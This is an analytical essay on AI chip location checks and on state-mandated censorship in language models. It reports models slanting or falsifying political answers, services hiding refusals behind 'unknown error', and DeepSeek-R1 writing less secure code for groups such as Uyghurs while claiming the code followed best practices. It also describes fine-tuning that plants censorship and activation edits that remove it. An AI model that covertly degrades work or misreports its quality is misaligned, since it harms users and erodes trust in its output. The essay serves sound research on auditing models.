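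On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that rent out AI chips, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in American government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. In his written statement, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

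The American government has also tightened the export rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported in June on guidance meant to stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's strongest chips through subsidiaries abroad. New Commerce Department rules deal with customers who use chips remotely without owning them. These rules focus on countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

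The Chip Security Act has moved slowly. A version that House members drafted in August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a location check before any covered chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item that the senator republished, reported in July 2026 that senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence act, together with two others on exports to China. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the defence act, according to *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026).

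The industry's main objection is that the technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had told him privately that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

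### How signal delay shows where a chip is

The bill allows more than one method. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists inspections of the buyer's premises, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and checks based on signal delay. In some cases, a manufacturer could therefore comply without adding anything to the chip.

The delay check uses "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the reply took. If the round trip took a time $t$ and the signal travelled at speed $v$, the distance $d$ between them is at most

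$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Suppose a Malaysian company has bought the chip and the landmark server is in Singapore. The chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so the round trip is at most 2,000 km and the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The nearest large Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A radio link could be 50% faster than fibre, but that would raise the limit only to 1,500 km, so the chip is not in China.

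A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore through fibre. A slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip, because the delay may come from a busy network or an indirect cable route. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km, an area that includes Malaysia and much of China. The method is also less useful near borders. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border.

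Satellite positioning would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite signals often can't get through data centre walls and that smugglers could fake them. The delay check also reveals less than satellite positioning, giving only a maximum distance and none of the data on the chip.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then sign the replies while the chip worked in China. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

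The cost seems manageable. Transformer quotes an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for the firmware update. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because manufacturers put chips into servers that are hard to trace inside complicated data centres. The industry also wants proof that the technology works worldwide before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that nobody can prove this without deploying the technology first.

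*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the best method would be a delay check, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. This would give investigators useful leads on smuggling, though not conclusive evidence. The paper also finds significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

### Four designs under the test

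A location check or shut-off in a chip meets the first two conditions of the test for a harmful hidden function, because the chip is a product and somebody adds the feature on purpose. Whether it meets the other three depends on the design.

| Design | Concealed from the buyer? | Possible harm | State involved? | Harmful hidden function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published check the buyer can switch off | No | Slight | Not necessarily | No |
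| Published check required by law | No | Reveals a rough location | Yes | No |
| Secret tracker inside a server | Yes | Reveals an exact location | Yes | Arguably |
| Remote shut-off | Depends on the maker | Stops the system | If a state orders or uses it | Yes, if secret |

Fleet Intelligence was close to the first design when Nvidia introduced it. For a neocloud outside the United States, it is now closer to the second, because the neocloud can't refuse the software and remain a normal Nvidia customer. This requirement comes from Nvidia, not from a law. The neocloud's customers may not know about the tool. The norm's first sentence protects end users, so a provider should tell them if the software reveals anything about their work.

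A check under the Chip Security Act would also pass the test if the published description fully covered what the chip sends, to whom and how often. Firmware that secretly sent anything more would contain a hidden function, even if the law required the check itself. The manufacturer could make this less likely by letting independent experts examine the firmware.

The secret tracker is harder to judge. A device taped inside a box isn't part of an ICT product, but one inside a server alters what the buyer receives. A state put it there deliberately and secretly. The harm is less clear, because the reports mention only location, not the data on the server. A company that publishes its address loses little, but a defence ministry might consider its data centre's location secret, and the tracker would then breach confidentiality.

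In Levite's terms, these trackers are discrete interventions, because the authorities chose particular shipments. They also fit the Global Commission's exception for altering a few devices in a criminal investigation. On the narrow reading of the norm, other states have no ground for complaint. On the broad reading, China could complain about a tracker inside a server, but its case would be weaker than if the tracker collected data. A buyer's alarm would still be understandable. Someone who finds an unknown transmitter in a server can't easily tell that it reports only a location, and the Lebanon pagers showed that a small added device can do serious harm.

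A secret remote shut-off is a much clearer case, because stopping a chip makes the system unavailable. If a government ordered the shut-off, all five conditions would hold. The test would not cover a shut-off that the maker had publicly disclosed.

### Does disclosure settle the matter?

Some think a disclosed shut-off doesn't violate the norm, even though it can stop a hospital's computers as completely as a secret one. They can point to the word "hidden", which would be pointless if the norm covered every feature a buyer disliked. Disclosure also lets buyers choose another chip, ask for a lower price or keep the chips on a network that outside signals can't reach. Owners already accept remote control of many ordinary products, such as phones that a company can lock after a theft. If every such control violated the norm, so would the update channels that most security depends on.

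The opposing argument is that a foreign state's control over a product is itself the harm. A buyer has little choice if the best chips all come from companies under the same government, and advance notice of a shut-off would help little in a crisis. The buyer's system would work only as long as that government allowed it to, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence that the norm's first sentence is meant to protect.

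American officials have accepted this argument when the United States was the buyer. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned Chinese and Russian software for connecting cars to the internet, partly because it feared that those governments could control the cars remotely. The Pentagon made a similar argument about Anthropic's power to change its own models. The US government therefore can't easily dismiss China's concern about a chip that Washington could switch off.

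The first argument is the stronger reading of the norm's second sentence, so a published location check is not a harmful hidden function. The second argument gives a buyer good reason to choose another supplier, and perhaps to complain that a disclosed shut-off undermines confidence under the norm's first sentence. But that complaint is weak because the first sentence is limited to reasonable steps.

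Location checks could lead to features that restrict how chips are used. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places if manufacturers added the necessary controls. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a Senate version under which the government would study further security features within a year and could make them compulsory within two years after that. Foster plans a separate bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. If unlicensed chips were built not to run, Chinese officials would be largely right about the direction of American policy, though they have not shown that the H20 had a backdoor.

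CSET recommends that an independent body run the landmark servers, which could reassure buyers that nobody is using the check for anything else. But the US office that enforces export controls would have to certify the body, so a government that distrusts the US government would probably distrust the body too.

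## How do states build censorship and political alignment into AI models?

State-mandated alignment means training or filtering a model to give or withhold certain answers because a state requires it. China has the most detailed published rules of this kind. The United States, India and Russia influence models' political answers in narrower or less visible ways. Such rules matter for the supply chain norm because their effects can remain in model weights that people in other countries download. Whether those effects count as harmful hidden functions is a separate question.

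### China's rules and pass marks

China's basic rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4, as Pan and Xu (2026) quote it in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms "the nation's image". If a service could shape public opinion or help people mobilise, the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. Companies that break the rules face penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

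The Measures set no limit on how many forbidden answers a model may give. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set numerical limits in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then turned these requirements into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is officially a recommendation, but it supports the filing process, so a company that wants to launch a service has good reason to follow it.

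The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of socialist core values, where incitement to overthrow the socialist system appears beside terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Many of these would look familiar to a European regulator. Companies build banks of test questions around the risks, update them at least once a month, and test samples from them:

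| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---:|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The limit on refusals means a company can't pass by making its model silent on everything political. The questions a general-purpose model should answer must include some about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse only 15 in a sample of 300. Its answers must also avoid harming the national image. The safest way to meet both requirements is to train the model to give the official account. This last point is an inference from the pass marks, since companies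 don't normally publish their question banks.

The same standard requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning, although earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor working. The 2024 document also required a supply chain security assessment of a model's hardware and software. For a Chinese developer, controlling political content and securing the supply chain are therefore parts of one compliance process.

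The filing system is public and growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that companies had filed 748 services by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Local regulators had registered another 955 applications that call a filed model. Each application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so users can see that a service went through the process, but not which answers the company had to change.

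It is unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. CSET (2025) doubts that they will all follow it in the rush to release new models. But Pan and Xu cite reports that the regulator's teams audit models and focus on politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking political and pornographic content.

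### Where the rules take effect

A developer can apply the rules to the training data, during fine-tuning, or in a filter on the finished service.

**Training data.** The company samples each source before collecting text from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the collected text with keywords, classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) and manual checks. A model may learn little about an event if the filter removes most accounts of it. The Chinese web already lacks much of this material after decades of censorship, so a model trained mainly on Chinese pages could have similar gaps even without new filtering.

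In **fine-tuning**, the company trains the model on sensitive questions paired with approved answers or refusals. This changes how the model responds but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to 32 sensitive questions in English but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese.

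A filter on the service, separate from the model, checks what the user types, and often the model's answer, against keywords or with a classifier. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Companies must also suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. Pan and Xu saw services end and delete whole conversations. If a model runs on a phone, the company must put a keyword filter on the phone.

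Data filtering and fine-tuning shape a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets their effects. The hosted filter stays on the company's servers. A tax office that runs a Chinese model on its own machines therefore avoids the filter but may still get the Chinese government's account of Taiwan's status.

Two recent tests detected the hosted filter. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports on the official service of its developer, Moonshot, but answered all 20 when researchers sent identical requests through another service. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals made up only 0.08% of attempts across eight models from Chinese providers in the final results, but they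 affected purely financial work. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China with an error message, so the refusals didn't come from the model, Kimi K3.

The best-known evidence of censorship in downloadable weights comes from DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gathered 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models treated as harmless. They selected the prompts for this difference, so the number doesn't show how often R1 censors in general. In a separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored every question on 66 of them.

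R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step when it censored. In the main collection, 2.7% of the censored answers were refusals. The rest were stock statements, such as the claim that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of the English prompts. This suggests DeepSeek added much of the censorship in R1's later training, and that the web text used to train both models mattered less. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had selected prompts that R1 censored.

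### How Chinese and other models compare

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models at most 2.8%. Some answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

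The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general difference in ability or caution is unlikely to explain it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's country of origin mattered more than the language. ChatGLM had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before the Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation having increased censorship, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

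A later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), separated politics from general caution more clearly. It requested help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Asked in English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. Four American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

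The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often (59.7%) than requests to express an opinion (32.6%), even when the activity supported the government. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but delete posts that could bring people together. This similarity makes it less likely that the models were just avoiding politics in general. But Liu and colleagues counted blocks by hosted services as refusals, so their results can't show how much of the behaviour is in the weights.

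Refusals are an increasingly poor measure of censorship. In Chinese, 23% of the political answers in that study avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images. They separated refusals from answers that promoted the Chinese government's account, such as calling a detention centre in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the second kind of answer became much more common:

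| Model | Refusals | Answers promoting the official account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

An AI judge rated these answers. It missed more than half of those that human experts said promoted the official account, but rarely flagged others by mistake, so the true rates may be higher. Across all nine models, such answers were nearly three times as common in Chinese as in English, and American and French models also showed the increase.

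Frank found a similar change in Qwen's text models. Qwen3-8B refused 25% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while two Qwen3.5 models refused none, and their answers received the highest possible score for following the party line. Each figure is based on only 16 questions. The trend is what one would expect if developers were training models to pass a test that limits refusals, but neither study shows that the Chinese standard caused it.

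Not every Chinese model behaves this way. Frank also compared how often 38 models refused questions about China and matching questions about Western events. The gap exceeded 20 percentage points in only four, three Chinese models and Amazon's Nova. The test counted only refusals, so it missed slanted answers. Small samples can also be misleading. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 88 points with eight questions to nine points with 32.

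American models also show political bias. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek R1, refused political content that showed little sign of harmful intent. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. The political slant of the descriptions varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question, and American models also differed from each other on progressive values. A model's political slant therefore does not by itself show that a state required it.

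### Removing the censorship, and passing it on

Anyone who has the weights can try to train the censorship out. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them. The resulting model, R1-1776, didn't censor its answers to any of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected, and Perplexity found that it reasoned as well as before. But its answers could still be wrong. For example, it wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

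Another method edits the model while it runs. At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, $h$. Frank calculated the average difference between these lists for sensitive and ordinary questions, scaled it to length one to get a direction $\hat v$, and changed $h$ to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of $h$ that points in the sensitive direction. Frank used values from 2 to 20, which make that part point in the opposite direction.

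The results were weaker than Frank's claim that the method removes censorship cleanly from most models. Across three models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive answers fell from six to four. In Qwen3-8B, the edit stopped the refusals but damaged the model's knowledge. The edited model described the wrong event in 39% of its answers, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a more successful attempt, in which another group removed the weights most associated with censorship in R1 and largely preserved the model's abilities. A ministry could use such a model, but it would have to trust whoever edited it.

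Censorship can also pass to models that other developers build. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues found R1's censorship in no more than 0.3% of the distilled models' answers to their English prompts. DeepSeek's examples probably contained very little about Chinese politics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites *R1dacted* as evidence that R1's censorship passed to such models.

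The researchers then showed how easily a model could have picked up censorship from R1's answers. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The fine-tuned model censored its answers to 95.5% of a separate set of questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell. When the censored examples all contained the same refusal, ten were enough to produce a censorship rate of 98.5%. The censorship also spread to Chinese political subjects that the 30 examples didn't cover.

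A developer can also inherit a slant from the starting model. Frank tested what appears to be one of the six distilled models, which DeepSeek had built on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Human reviewers judged that 78% of its answers to sensitive questions in Chinese followed the party line. Naseh and colleagues had tested the distilled models only with English prompts and looked for refusals and stock statements, which may be why they found almost nothing. A related Qwen model followed the party line in 94% of its answers, so the slant may have come from Alibaba's training of Qwen rather than from R1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers who build on open weights inherit any flaws in them.

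### Requirements in other countries

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covering language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. They must also be politically neutral and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples of such bias is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, in images it generated.

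The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules. It doesn't cover private sales, set a question bank or pass mark, or require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Developers may build in partisan judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

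The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents, including a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and provide a way for users to report biased answers. They can also ask for items such as the system prompt or bias test results, but the order discourages them from demanding the model's weights. An agency may therefore learn more about a supplier's political choices than the public does.

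The order could still affect people outside the government, because training a separate model for federal agencies is expensive and a developer might instead change the model it sells to everyone. Critics also doubt that the order is neutral, because the only ideology it names is one the administration opposes. The government could use a vague standard to pressure a company without specifying which answers it wants changed.

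India tried a broader approach but soon scaled it back. In February 2024 a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini model answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the government advised large platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models in India, and to make sure that AI didn't threaten the integrity of elections. Two weeks later, after industry complaints, it dropped the permission requirement but still wanted warning labels on such models. The advisory had no penalties of its own, but the government used it to remind companies that they could face prosecution under existing law.

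Russia's influence is harder to trace. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Some of these refusals may not have been censorship, since the researchers also counted answers that the model didn't know the person. Russian developers have reason to be cautious, because spreading "false information" about the armed forces has been a crime since March 2022, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The law doesn't specify which answers a model must give, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from a government order or a company's fear of prosecution.

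## Is state-mandated censorship a harmful hidden function?

Most political censorship in AI models fails the five-part test, because a slanted answer doesn't compromise a computer system. Censorship might meet the test if a model quietly alters documents an institution gives it, or if political training makes a model write insecure code for some users. CrowdStrike, an American security company, published evidence of insecure code like this in November 2025, but nobody has yet reproduced the result.

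### Where the two sides disagree

Suppose a foreign ministry runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, and its staff use it to prepare briefings. Someone who wants to apply the norm can argue that the model easily meets most of the test. The model is a product, its developer trained it to give certain answers, the Chinese government requires those answers, and nobody told the ministry.

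The effects could be widespread. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, counted 440 million downloads of Alibaba's public models by the end of July 2025 and more than 100,000 models that others had built on Qwen. The slant can also appear on subjects that seem harmless. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a study that found Communist Party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism.

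A political leaning can fairly be called a "function" if researchers can locate it inside a model and measure its effect. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports a distinct pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, labels it "Chinese government alignment", and presents a test designed to measure its effect on answers to 30 neutral questions. This work weakens the objection that a political leaning isn't a function at all.

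Opponents can also say that nothing is hidden, because China publishes its rules. But the ministry can't learn from those rules which answers the developer changed. If it downloaded a renamed copy, it may not even know that Chinese rules shaped the model.

The state's role is less certain than it looks. China's Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so releasing the same weights abroad was the developer's choice. A slanted answer also doesn't prove that a government asked for it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. No Chinese rule required this, and the models probably learned the slant from Chinese text that censors had shaped.

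An accuser would also have to specify which copy of a model it had tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects differed significantly from those of other models, but the answers from a copy on Amazon's cloud service did not. The Amazon result is hard to reconcile with that of Naseh and colleagues, who had found extensive censorship in R1 without the official service's filters.

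The main obstacle to treating state-mandated censorship as a harmful hidden function is the harm condition in the 2021 United Nations guidance. A model that gives a ministry a false account of the Tiananmen killings misleads the ministry but doesn't compromise its systems. The same is true of propaganda that a model has picked up from the web.

### Refusals, omissions and slanted answers

An open refusal is easy to notice. In *InfoOps Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China. Anyone who tries a few such requests will see the difference and can use another model for that work.

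Some refusals look like technical faults. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran on Kimi K2.5 through the model developer's service. When researchers gave it a headline about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the service cut off the reply and reported only "unknown error". A user would probably look for a technical problem. This comes closer to a harmful hidden function than an open refusal does, because the agent couldn't finish a legitimate task and the reason was hidden. However, the error message may just have been badly written. The block was also in the hosted service, so a ministry running its own copy of the model would avoid it.

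Omissions and slanted answers are harder to detect, because the reader must already know what is missing. Testing in only one language may also miss censorship. Frank found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese.

Whether an omission harms a system depends on the task. If a ministry official asks a model for its own account of events in Xinjiang, a slanted reply is only a bad answer. But if the official asks it to translate a 40-page report and it drops the paragraph on detentions, it has altered the ministry's data, which is a loss of integrity in the ordinary security sense. An inspector can establish this by comparing the translation with the original, without deciding who is right about Xinjiang.

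Models often make mistakes in translation, so opponents could reasonably attribute one missing paragraph to error. That explanation is poor if the model drops paragraphs about Xinjiang from nine reports in ten but similar paragraphs about other countries from only one in ten.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

Insecure code is the most direct link between censorship and security, because it can let intruders into a system whatever anyone thinks of the politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested R1 on 50 coding tasks. The researchers told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code and, in 120 of the 121 versions of the prompt, added words about the customer that had nothing to do with the task, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent each version of each task five times, for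 a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran the downloaded model directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could affect the results.

Another AI model scored the security of each program from 1 to 5. A human expert scored 85 of the programs as a check, and the AI judge identified the vulnerable ones with 91% accuracy.

When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of the programs R1 wrote were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. It also reported that mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, the spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure.

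The examples are more alarming than the averages. Asked for code to handle PayPal payments for the Tibetan bank, R1 put passwords and keys directly into the program and used an unsafe way of reading customers' data. It then wrote that the program followed "PayPal's best practices". In a later test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community group, but the site didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page and see members' data. CrowdStrike repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

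R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after producing a plan for the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but it is hardly hidden, because the user sees the refusal.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this had spread to its code. Researchers call this kind of spread "emergent misalignment". *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, though larger models were more susceptible and R1 is very large. The paper also studied the reverse process, in which training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere. The Decoder mentions another possibility, that R1 had seen little good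 training material connected with places such as Tibet.

CrowdStrike's first results, released in September 2025, are also better explained by an accident than by a plan. According to The Decoder, more than 42% of programs for Islamic State were flawed. A saboteur working for Beijing might well target Uyghur groups, but would have a less obvious reason to target Islamic State. A model that had learned to treat disapproved groups badly would produce flawed code for Islamic State too.

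On this evidence, the insecure code meets the test's conditions on product, concealment and harm, but not its condition on purpose, because the Chinese government required political training rather than insecure code. Norm (j), on reporting vulnerabilities, therefore fits better. This conclusion would change if DeepSeek knowingly left the flaw in a later model. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the company had not officially responded to the findings.

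### How solid is the result?

CrowdStrike sells security products, including ones for AI, so it benefits when customers worry about AI-written code. It published its method and an innocent explanation, but it gave a vulnerability rate for only one politically sensitive combination. Uren (2025) suspected in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that the company had picked its worst results.

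The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, the gap measured in standard errors is

$$z=\frac{0.272-0.190}{\sqrt{2\times 0.231\times 0.769/250}}\approx 2.2$$

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. A gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions to compare with the baseline, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising even if the added words did nothing. The effects that CrowdStrike reported for Uyghurs and Falun Gong would be better evidence if it published the numbers behind them.

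The comparison may also be unfair. In the September results, about 23% of ordinary programs were flawed. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a *Washington Post* report that gave this figure for industrial control software. If the two releases are comparable, adding Tibet raised the rate by about four percentage points, not eight.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher posting as gersonkroiz, describes several failed attempts to reproduce the effect, including telling R1 that its employer promoted Falun Gong ideology. But in one of these tests, R1's code was vulnerable 85% of the time even without political words, so that rate had little room to rise. The researcher also had no security background, and CrowdStrike had left out details that might matter.

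Other studies suggest that a customer's identity usually makes little difference to code security. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, added details about eight industries, including defence and nuclear power, to coding requests for six models. The share of programs flagged fell from 14.0% to 11.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found that users' demographic details had no systematic effect on security in two Western models. Neither study used politically sensitive words, so they don't contradict CrowdStrike's result, which, if right, would make such words an exception.

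The closest follow-up is Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), in which the American defence contractor tested four Chinese models and one American one. It measured how the vulnerability of their code changed when the customer was a US federal agency, and how often they refused American government tasks on subjects sensitive in China:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals |
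|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose. Its results give little support to the idea that censorship causes them. Working for an American agency isn't a forbidden subject in China, and MiniMax, which refused most often, showed a much smaller change than Qwen. However, five models are too few for any pattern to mean much.

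The study has other problems. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* says the Chinese models refused the China-related version of each paired task "in all cases", which doesn't fit DeepSeek's 8%. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. It also sells AI evaluation services, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out.

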